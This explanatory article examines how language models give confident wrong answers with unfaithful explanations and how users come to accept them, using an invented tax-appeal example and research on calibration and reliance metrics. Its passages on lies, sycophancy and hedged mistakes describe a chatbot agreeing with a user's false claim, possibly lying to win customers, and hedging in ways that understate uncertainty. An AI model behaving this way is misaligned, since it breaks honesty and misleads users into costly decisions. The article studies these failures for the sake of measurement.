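# When people accept confident but wrong AI answers

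## What the failure consists of

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The same process produces right and wrong answers, in equally fluent prose. Many wrong answers do no harm because the subject is trivial or the reader notices the error. The failure described here occurs when four things happen together: the answer is wrong on a point that matters, its wording signals no doubt, the accompanying explanation does not reflect how the answer was produced, and the user believes the answer and acts on it. This pattern can be called "compound failure", though that is a description and not an established technical term. Researchers have mostly studied the parts separately. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that largely separate communities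 study hallucination, overconfidence and unfaithful reasoning, using incompatible terms.

### An invented example

This case and the law in it are invented. Marta, who owns a bakery, receives a notice from her city, dated 1 March, raising her business tax. The law gives her 30 days from that date to appeal, so her deadline is 31 March. She asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal, and it answers 60 days from the day the notice arrived, because the law protects small businesses from losing their right of appeal through slow post. The notice arrived on 4 March, so Marta marks 3 May in her calendar as the deadline. She books her accountant for mid-April and, expecting to win, puts down a deposit on a new oven.

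The wrong deadline is a material error, one that would change what a reasonable user believes or does. A wrong founding year for the city's appeals board would be just as false, but it would not have changed what Marta did. Consumer law uses a similar test, which the FTC (2016), the US consumer-protection agency, traces to its 1983 policy statement on deception. The agency asks whether a misleading claim is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decision. If the claim mainly affects one group, the agency judges reasonableness from that group's point of view, which for Marta's question would be that of a shop owner without a lawyer. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union applied a similar standard to news in 2025, when participants from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the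 user, and found at least one in 45% of the answers. That figure includes issues other than factual errors, so it does not estimate how often assistants get facts wrong.

Sixty days is a believable mistake. Suppose the same city allows 60 days for claiming a tax refund. The chatbot has then confused the right rule with a related one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a human audit of 500 confident errors in which 44.2% were of this type, such as naming Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré. Another 9.4% were plausible numbers or similar-sounding names that the model generated when it had no relevant knowledge. The first type is harder to catch, in Marta's case because an acquaintance who once claimed a refund might confirm the 60 days.

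Stated confidence is the likelihood of being right that a reply conveys, in words or as a percentage. The reply to Marta conveys near certainty because it contains no "probably" and no advice to check the notice. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If an AI is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

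An answer may also come with an explanation. Many models generate a reasoning trace before the final answer, and the user may see all of it, a summary or none of it. A post hoc explanation comes after the answer, like the sentence about slow post. Either kind is faithful if it names what actually led the model to its answer, which is separate from whether it is true. The slow-post sentence is neither true nor faithful, because the city has no such rule and, in this story, the number came from the refund deadline. If a chatbot cited a real statute that played no part in producing its answer, the explanation would be true but unfaithful. An explanation is diagnostic if it helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A pointer to the line on the notice that states the deadline would be diagnostic for Marta even if it was unfaithful, because she could read the line herself.

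People give unfaithful explanations too, without lying. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people routinely explain their choices with plausible reasons that were not the real ones. The paper introduces the term "Coherence Paradox" for internally consistent explanations that systematically diverge from reality, with the consistency hiding the divergence. This is perhaps the named concept closest to compound failure. In one experiment, a model chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its stated reasons matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. When the model tuned the training of a neural network, where the relevant quantities are easier to observe, the figures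 were 60% and 90% respectively. The results cover only two domains, compare explanations with the world rather than with the model's inner workings, and involve no users.

Marta accepts the answer when she judges it correct or adopts it, here by writing 3 May in her calendar. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) uses the term overreliance for accepting a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. Three quantities describe acceptance across many people and many answers. Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of wrong AI answers that users judge correct or adopt. False trust is the share of wrong answers among the AI answers that users judge correct. Discrimination is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones, so it is zero for somebody who accepts everything.

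She builds on the error when she bases later decisions on it, such as the accountant's appointment and the oven deposit. If she now asks the chatbot for a week-by-week plan that ends on 3 May, the plan may be excellent, but every date in it will be based on the wrong deadline.

Each of these steps can happen without leading to the next. Marta could have received the same confident answer and still checked the notice, and a chatbot can give a correct deadline with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it arrived at it.

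### Hallucination as confident incorrectness

"Hallucination" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a strict definition, in which a hallucination is a confident incorrect response and a response is confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They give two reasons for using expressed uncertainty as the test. Nearly everything a current model generates is fluent, so fluency can't be used to tell responses apart. And a wrong answer without a hedge is more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check it. Asking models to state their confidence as a percentage would have added little to the wording, because in their data models gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer.

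Much of the research on hallucination has measured something that doesn't fit this definition. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however the model expressed it, 21% used the word for output that departs from a source document, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 said the two should be kept separate, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, but the same people answered both questions, so who chose to reply is unlikely to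 explain the gap between what they recommend and what they report doing.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "hallucination" more broadly, for plausible but nonfactual content, whether or not it is stated confidently. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) applies the word to explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. By that definition, Marta's hallucination would be the sentence about slow post, not the 60 days. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations from confident wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues equate. It reports that AI tools might be hallucinating less while still giving wrong answers in very confident language, but under the strict definition those answers are hallucinations. A falling "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which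 definition was used to measure it.

Kim and colleagues then sort wrong answers by asking the same question again, varying the phrasing, the instructions and the decoding settings (which control how much chance enters the choice of words) without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If the model answers no version correctly and never admits doubt, the error is a confabulation, the clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell and believe. If it answers no version correctly but says something like "I don't know" at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination.

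If Marta asks "What is the time limit for appealing a business tax notice here?" and the AI answers 30 days, the original answer she got was a semantic illusion. If the AI answers 60 days however anyone words the question, the original answer was a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on trivia and other short factual questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Then they added one more instruction, inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same, at 64%. So for most of the confabulations, the models could have admitted ignorance, but the earlier instructions had not prompted them to. Whether the same holds for much larger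 models is unknown.

The split matters for what a user or developer can do. Methods that rely on uncertainty signals corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a meaningful rate, roughly 20%. Semantic illusions are also hard for a user to expose. For a typical one, the model answered correctly in only 13% (Llama) or 17% (Gemma) of 30 rephrasings of the question. If Marta asked again, she would probably get another wrong answer and might well take the repetition for confirmation.

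The labels depend on how many versions of a question are tried. Another rephrasing can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound on what the model cannot retrieve. In practice the labels settle after about ten paraphrases. A larger problem is that the labels apply to questions, not to individual replies. Suppose Marta's chatbot never produces "30 days" but would have admitted ignorance under a different instruction. Kim and colleagues would classify her question as expressed uncertainty, although she read a flat "60 days". That is defensible in a study of detection methods, but not in a study of what users come to believe, because Marta sees only one reply. When classifying single replies, a wrong answer that expresses no doubt is a hallucination, and expressed uncertainty means a reply that itself declines to answer or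 warns that it may be wrong.

### Lies, agreement and hedged mistakes

"Hallucination" describes what a reply looks like, while "lying" and "sycophancy" describe how it came about. More than one of these words can apply to the same sentence.

Lying requires more than saying something false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves lying for cases where the model has the true answer and an incentive to give a false one. Marta's case meets neither definition. Shi and colleagues use "deception" more broadly, for any output that systematically induces false beliefs, so they count a hallucination as "behavioral deception". They treat strategic deception as a separate category, which requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents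 misleading the recipient as serving that objective, and selects the false output for that reason.

The case becomes borderline if the chatbot is on the website of a firm that sells help with late appeals and has instructions to win customers, because the firm gains business when people miss the deadline. The model may still give the right deadline when the question is phrased differently. That shows only that the right answer was accessible, which is true of every semantic illusion, so it doesn't establish that the model lied. A better check, one of several that Shi and colleagues list, is to change the incentive. If the answer becomes 30 days once the sales instructions are removed, a lie is more likely. If it stays at 60, an ordinary error is the better explanation.

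Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the model's response shifts towards it; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or warranted correction. In a simple example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. Marta asked an open question, so she gave no cue and the response was not sycophantic.

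The case would be harder to judge if she had written "I have 60 days to appeal, right?" and the chatbot had said yes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) restricts factual sycophancy to claims that the model would otherwise recognize as false, so one has to know how the chatbot would have answered a neutral question. If it would reliably have said 30 days, the yes was sycophantic. If its neutral answers would have varied between 30, 45 and 60 days, the model had no consistent answer to begin with.

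Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They asked a model each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how much its answers varied. In a separate conversation, they let the model choose an answer and then suggested a wrong alternative. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggestion 5.5% of the time when its answers had never varied and 21.9% of the time when they had. On medical diagnosis, the two rates were almost equal, at 16.6% and 18.1%. Uncertainty therefore accounts for some of the switching, and how much depends on the subject.

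*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that hallucination and sycophancy are formally the same problem. In both, the system pursues something easy to observe (fluency in hallucination, the user's agreement in sycophancy) instead of the real goal, because its model of the world does not distinguish the two. The failures may share an origin, but the distinction is still useful to Marta, because neutral wording removes the cue that sycophancy needs but does not correct a model that has the wrong deadline to begin with.

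An honest, hedged mistake is in principle the easiest to separate from this failure. "I think it is 60 days, but I am not sure; check the notice" is just as wrong and just as material, but it warns Marta, though she may still ignore the warning. The hard cases are hedges that don't apply to the wrong claim. Suppose the chatbot had written, "You have 60 days. For complex cases, consult a tax adviser." That reply expresses caution about complex cases but not about the number, and an owner with a simple case would read it as permission to go ahead. Shi and colleagues list hedging that understates uncertainty among the ways to mislead without stating a falsehood. Under the strict definition, the deadline is still a hallucination, because the reply expresses no doubt about it.

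## How each step is measured and how the steps combine

Calibration and acceptance are averages over many answers, so Marta's one conversation can't show whether her chatbot is generally overconfident or whether its users trust it too much. To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence score for every answer and a judgement of whether it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three kinds of score: the probability the model assigned to the words it generated, a figure it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can disagree for the same model, and a user normally sees only the text, so a model with well-calibrated internal probabilities may still tell Marta "60 days" with no sign of doubt.

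Developers seldom publish any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and note that the earlier GPT-4 report did cover calibration.

### Scoring a model's confidence

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

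$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* of each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

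Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but state their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The chatbot that always states 70% has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The one that varies between 90% and 40% has the same ECE, but 24 of its 30 errors are among its low-confidence answers. Only the Brier score and AUROC differ between the two.

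*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the reason by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three chatbots. The chatbot that varies its confidence has no calibration gap and a resolution of 0.06, so its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. The chatbot that always states 95% has no resolution and a calibration gap of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so its score is 0.21 + 0.25² = 0.2725.

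Real models can behave like the chatbot that always states 70%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence signals on 842 questions. The models got about 28% right, and their stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to that average. Agreement among ten repeated answers was a better guide to whether an answer was right, with twice the resolution and a lower Brier score.

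ECE can also be low even when some answers are confident and wrong, and those answers matter most here. If 95 of 100 answers are perfectly calibrated and the other five are wrong, stated with 99% confidence and alone in their bin, the ECE is only about 0.05. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.99.

None of these scores measures the share of wrong answers that come without a warning, so that share has to be counted directly. When a model states percentages, the count depends on which percentages a reader would take as a warning. If 40% counts as a warning and 90% doesn't, the chatbot with varying confidence gives no warning on 6 of its 30 errors. The chatbot that always states 70% warns on all 30 of its errors if readers take 70% as a warning, and on none if they don't.

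A well-calibrated model won't necessarily decline to answer when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three benchmarks. The models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but the models didn't decline more often. Most ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

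### What users accept

Wrong-answer acceptance, *w*, is the share of wrong answers that users accept. Discrimination is *r* − *w*, where *r* is the share of right answers that they accept. If users accept 75% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, their discrimination is 15 percentage points.

False trust also depends on *a*, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{w(1-a)}{w(1-a) + r\,a}$$

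If the AI is right half the time, the same users accept 75 of every 100 right answers and 60 of every 100 wrong ones, so false trust is 60 out of 135, or 44%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, there are 1,900 right answers for every 100 wrong ones. The users accept 1,425 of the right answers and still accept 60 of the wrong ones, so false trust falls to 60 out of 1,485, or 4%, even though they are no better at catching errors. Someone who accepted every answer from the more accurate AI would have a false trust of only 5%.

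Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, showing each participant four right and four wrong answers. They did this because false trust in a near-perfect AI would be rare even among people who weren't evaluating the answers at all. Fixing the accuracy makes it possible to compare kinds of explanation, but it also makes the study's false-trust percentages much higher than the same behaviour would produce with a more accurate chatbot.

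Discrimination doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy in this way, but it does depend on how readily people accept advice in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate this readiness from a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Roughly, each answer leaves an impression of how likely it is to be right, and the person accepts any answer that seems likely enough to pass some threshold. Right answers leave a slightly stronger impression on average. Someone with a lower threshold accepts more answers, both right and wrong. In the standard version of the model, which uses one bell curve for the impressions left by right answers and another for wrong ones, people who accept 75% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones have the same underlying ability as people who accept 95% and 89%. But discrimination is 15 percentage points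 in the first group and 6 in the second, because the second group's acceptance rates are close to the 100% limit.

The rates at which people accept right answers (*r*) and wrong answers (*w*) are worth reporting separately. An explanation that raises both has mostly made people more willing to accept answers, while one that raises *r* and lowers *w* has helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

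### When the user already has an answer

Some people who "accept" a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without the AI. To separate them from people whom the AI misled, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record what each person thinks first, then show the advice and let the person revise. They count only cases in which the AI contradicts the person and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

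$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{times the person is wrong and the AI is right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{times the person is right and the AI is wrong}}$$

Suppose someone answers 100 yes/no questions. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches in 24 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In another 20 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 15, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75. This means she accepts the wrong answer in 25% of those 20 cases. In the remaining 40 she and the AI agree, so those cases are left out of both ratios. A perfect score is 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues require less than this for "appropriate reliance", which they define as the person and the AI together doing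 better than either alone.

Leaving out cases where the person and the AI already agreed can greatly change the measured acceptance rate for wrong advice. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, people switched to right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases. They rejected wrong advice that contradicted them in 80%, so they accepted only a fifth of it. But the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and its wrong answer contradicted the person's in only 13%, so in roughly 10% the two had made the same mistake. If people kept the answers that the AI confirmed, they ended up with its wrong answer in rather more than half of the cases where it was wrong. This last figure is a rough calculation from averages.

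Researchers have not agreed on which cases to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a third scheme that labels all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final decision. When a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the traditional view counts the case as over-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, and the third scheme labels it "detrimental reliance". Several of the studies also report two measures that do not separate right advice from wrong: an agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements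 in which the user switches to the AI's answer.

Marta fits none of these schemes well, because she had no first answer. Twenty of the 22 studies ask participants for a first answer at some point, so much of this literature concerns people who have already committed to an answer. Asking Marta to guess might have made her look at the notice. Palod and colleagues instead had participants give their own answer first only if they said they knew it immediately, and the rest went straight to the AI's answer.

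For numerical answers, psychologists have long used the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If Marta had first guessed 40 days, read the chatbot's 60 and settled on 55, the weight would be 15/20 = 0.75. It would be the same if 60 were the right answer, because the weight measures how much the advice influenced her, not whether that influence was good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it suggested neutral quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

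The average weight also depends on how researchers calculate it. Suppose one person starts 10 days away from the advice and adopts it completely, while another starts 100 days away and ignores it. Their weights are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A single line fitted to both by least squares has a slope of about 0.01, because it gives far more influence to the person who started further away. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses both methods on AI recommendations and points out this difference.

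Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging whether reliance was appropriate by whether the advice turned out to be right. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet the usual measures tend to attribute the shortfall to the wrong advice they accepted. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and doesn't know the right answer in advance.

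Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. Given the information available, the AI has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 40% chance on the other 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 60 and the user on the 40, and expects 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. A user who follows the AI on 40 questions picked at random can expect 46. If those 40 were all questions where the AI has a 90% chance of being right, the user could expect 62. So this user loses 16 right answers by following the AI too rarely and another 16 by following it on the wrong questions. By the usual measure, the same user also over-relies on the AI, having accepted about 12 of its 30 wrong answers. Telling this user to trust the AI less would reduce the over-reliance but lead to fewer right answers overall.

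### The failure as a chain of probabilities

With these measures, the failure can be written as a product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(W) \times P(U \mid W) \times P(A \mid W, U) \times P(B \mid W, U, A)$$

*W* means that the answer is wrong on a material point, *U* that it carries no warning, *A* that the user accepts it and *B* that the user builds on it. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first covers only the answers that meet the earlier conditions. For example, 100 of 1,000 answers might be materially wrong, with 60 of those carrying no warning. If users accept 45 of the 60 and build on 30 of the 45, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 3%. Compound failure in the full sense also requires an unfaithful explanation, so its rate in this example is at most 3%.

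Multiplying a factor from a test of models by one from a separate experiment can give the wrong result, because users may accept wrong answers with and without a warning at different rates. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong answers carry no warning, and that users accept 75% of those but only 25% of the 40 with a warning. They then accept 45 without a warning and 10 with one, or 55 in total. If one study reports that 60% of the model's errors carry no warning, and another reports that users accept 55% of wrong answers, multiplying the two gives 33 unwarned and accepted errors, when the true count is 45.

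The second team's 55% is an average over errors with and without warnings, but the chain requires the rate for errors without them. The product is too low here because people accept unwarned errors more readily, though it would be too high if the unwarned errors fell in subjects that users know well. The totals alone, 60 of 100 errors without a warning and 55 accepted, show only that between 15 and 55 errors are both unwarned and accepted.

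Even the right conditional rate may not transfer from one study to another. Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer, so they gave high-school graduates problems from India's entrance examination for engineering colleges. Marta could have checked her answer by reading a letter in her own office, so how readily those participants accepted a wrong chemistry answer is weak evidence of how readily she accepts a wrong deadline.

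"Accepted" can also mean different things. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) finds that research often conflates suspecting that a response may be wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. Someone may doubt an answer, have no time to check it and use it anyway. Researchers would count that person as rejecting the answer if they asked "Is this answer correct?" but as accepting it if they looked at what the person did. To use the chain, researchers have to pick one meaning and keep it for every step.

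### Testing whether the steps make one another worse

In the example above, users accept 75% of the errors that come without a warning and 25% of those that come with one. This difference doesn't prove that the missing warning made users more trusting, because a model might hedge mostly on obscure questions, where people are suspicious anyway. To test whether the warning itself matters, researchers can write a confident and a hedged version of the same wrong answer and randomly assign each person to see one of them.

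A stricter question is whether two features reinforce each other. Here "compounding" means an interaction in a two-by-two experiment on wrong answers, in which the wording is either certain or hedged and the answer comes either with an explanation or without. The features compound if adding an explanation increases acceptance more when the wording is certain than when it is hedged. Suppose that the acceptance rates are as follows:

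| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged wording** | 10% | 20% |
| **Certain wording** | 50% | 65% |

The explanation adds 10 percentage points to a hedged answer and 15 to a certain one. By that count the features compound.

Many researchers would analyse the same data with logistic regression, which works in odds, the number of people who accept for each one who doesn't. When the wording is hedged, adding an explanation raises the odds from 10:90 to 20:80, which multiplies them by 2.25. When the wording is certain, it raises them from 50:50 to 65:35, which multiplies them by only 1.86. Measured in odds, the two features seem to weaken each other.

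Both calculations are correct, but they define "no interaction" differently. If the explanation raised acceptance of both wordings by the same number of percentage points, 60% of people would accept the answer worded as certain when it came with an explanation. If it multiplied the odds of acceptance by the same factor for both wordings, 69% would. The observed 65% is above the first figure and below the second.

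Percentage points are the better scale for judging harm because each point is one more person in a hundred who believes something false. Odds are useful for comparing groups that start from very different levels, since a rate of 95% has little room to rise. Some results hold on either scale. For example, if an explanation made people trust hedged answers less and confident answers more, the explanation and the confident wording would strengthen each other's effects on both scales. Researchers should state in advance which scale they will use and report all four percentages so that readers can calculate the result on the other.

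*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has a similar four-group design. Its experiment varied whether the AI's advice came with an explanation, and whether it came as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of data. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the explanations could have cut the odds of catching an error by nearly a third or raised them by a fifth. The experiment also didn't detect a difference between how explanations affected people's willingness to follow right advice and how they affected willingness to follow wrong advice. It didn't vary how certain the wording was, so it didn't test for compounding.

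The interval also shows how hard that question is to settle. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so a balanced experiment needs about four times as many participants to estimate it as precisely as the average effect of one feature. An experiment large enough to show that explanations increase acceptance may be much too small to show whether confident wording strengthens that effect. A finding of "no significant interaction" in such a study usually doesn't rule one out.

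### How much an error matters, and who decides

All of these rates give every material error the same weight. If one chatbot causes 20 accepted errors that cost users 5 euros each, and another causes two that cost 2,000 euros each, the second has the lower failure rate and does 40 times the damage. Weighting by severity means adding up costs instead of errors:

$$\text{Expected loss} = \sum_i P(\text{user accepts error } i) \times \text{cost}_i$$

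Calling errors material or immaterial is a crude way to weight them by their consequences, because it allows only two weights, one and zero. Guo and colleagues make finer distinctions by measuring every decision by its payoff. If a person and an AI are about equally likely to be right, relying on the one less likely to be right is only a small loss on average.

Palod and colleagues use a partial weighting, the F0.5 score. It combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that users accept, and gives precision more weight:

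$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A cautious user with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.82, while a trusting one with the two figures reversed scores 0.64. This weighting makes sense when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But precision is one minus false trust, so the score also rises when the AI gets more accurate and the users stay the same. The score also treats all wrong answers alike, as the experiment did by paying participants 25 cents for each correct judgement, whatever the question.

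Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide how harmful each error is, and the size of the error is a poor guide. If the chatbot had told Marta she had 28 days to appeal instead of 30, she would have appealed early and lost nothing. An answer of 32 days is wrong by the same amount, but it could make her miss the deadline and lose her chance to appeal. A rater who only compares the answer with the law would give both answers the same mark.

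Marta knows best what she will do with the deadline, but she can't rate an error she hasn't noticed. A tax lawyer would notice it but might not know about the oven. The chatbot's developer can collect ratings on a large scale but benefits from mild ones. The FTC's test, based on how a reasonable member of the affected group would act, is a workable compromise for a study, though the people applying it will sometimes disagree. Researchers can make the ratings less arbitrary by writing the rules before they see the answers, having at least two people rate each answer without knowing which model gave it, and reporting how often the raters disagreed.

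### What each kind of study can measure

| | Tests of the model alone | Experiments with people | Records of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers, and wrong answers without a warning** | Yes, for the questions tested | Researchers usually choose the share | Only if somebody checks a sample |
| **Acceptance** | No | Yes, of right and wrong answers | Mostly when it led to trouble |
| **Effect of wording or explanation on users** | No | Yes, with random assignment | Hard to separate from the type of question |
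| **Building on the error** | Only with simulated users | Within a session | Yes, but rarely with a total to compare |

Researchers can test the model alone on thousands of questions at little cost. They can also change the input to check whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which a user couldn't do. But the results hold for the test questions, which aren't a representative sample of what people ask chatbots.

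Experiments are the only good way to find out what causes people to accept a wrong answer, but they are often unrealistic. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Most of these participants had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than Marta would be with her own money. Or they may have been more alert because they knew someone was testing them.

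Records such as court rulings, complaints and chat logs show real stakes and sometimes follow an error for months, but they seldom provide a denominator. If Marta misses her deadline and takes the city to court, the ruling may mention the chatbot, but if she checks the notice and finds the mistake in time, there is no ruling and perhaps no trace outside her chat history. A hundred such rulings would prove that the failure happens, but its rate could still be almost anything.

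## Why models state errors as certain, and how often they do

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. During post-training, they adjust it to behave like a useful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages. It argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains none, and that the usual way of grading finished models rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature* and adds experiments on newer models.

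### How true text leads to false statements

Some wrong answers repeat mistakes in the training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude that cause by assuming that every training statement is true. They then compare generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier.

Take statements about people's birthdays. Half of a test pile comes from the training text and is true, and the other half is a random draw from all the plausible false ones. A language model can sort this pile because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The share of false statements the model generates then can't fall far below twice its error rate as a sorter:

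$$\text{err}_{\text{generating}} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{sorting}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. If the model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly, there are 364 false birthdays for each true one, and δ is 0.02, then at least 17.7% of the statements it generates are false.

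The factor of 2 arises because the false statements share half the pile equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. Rejecting true statements also means more errors. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Each true statement among them has a tiny probability in the model, so together they account for only a little of that total, and the rest must go to false ones.

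Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, so training should remove the gap.

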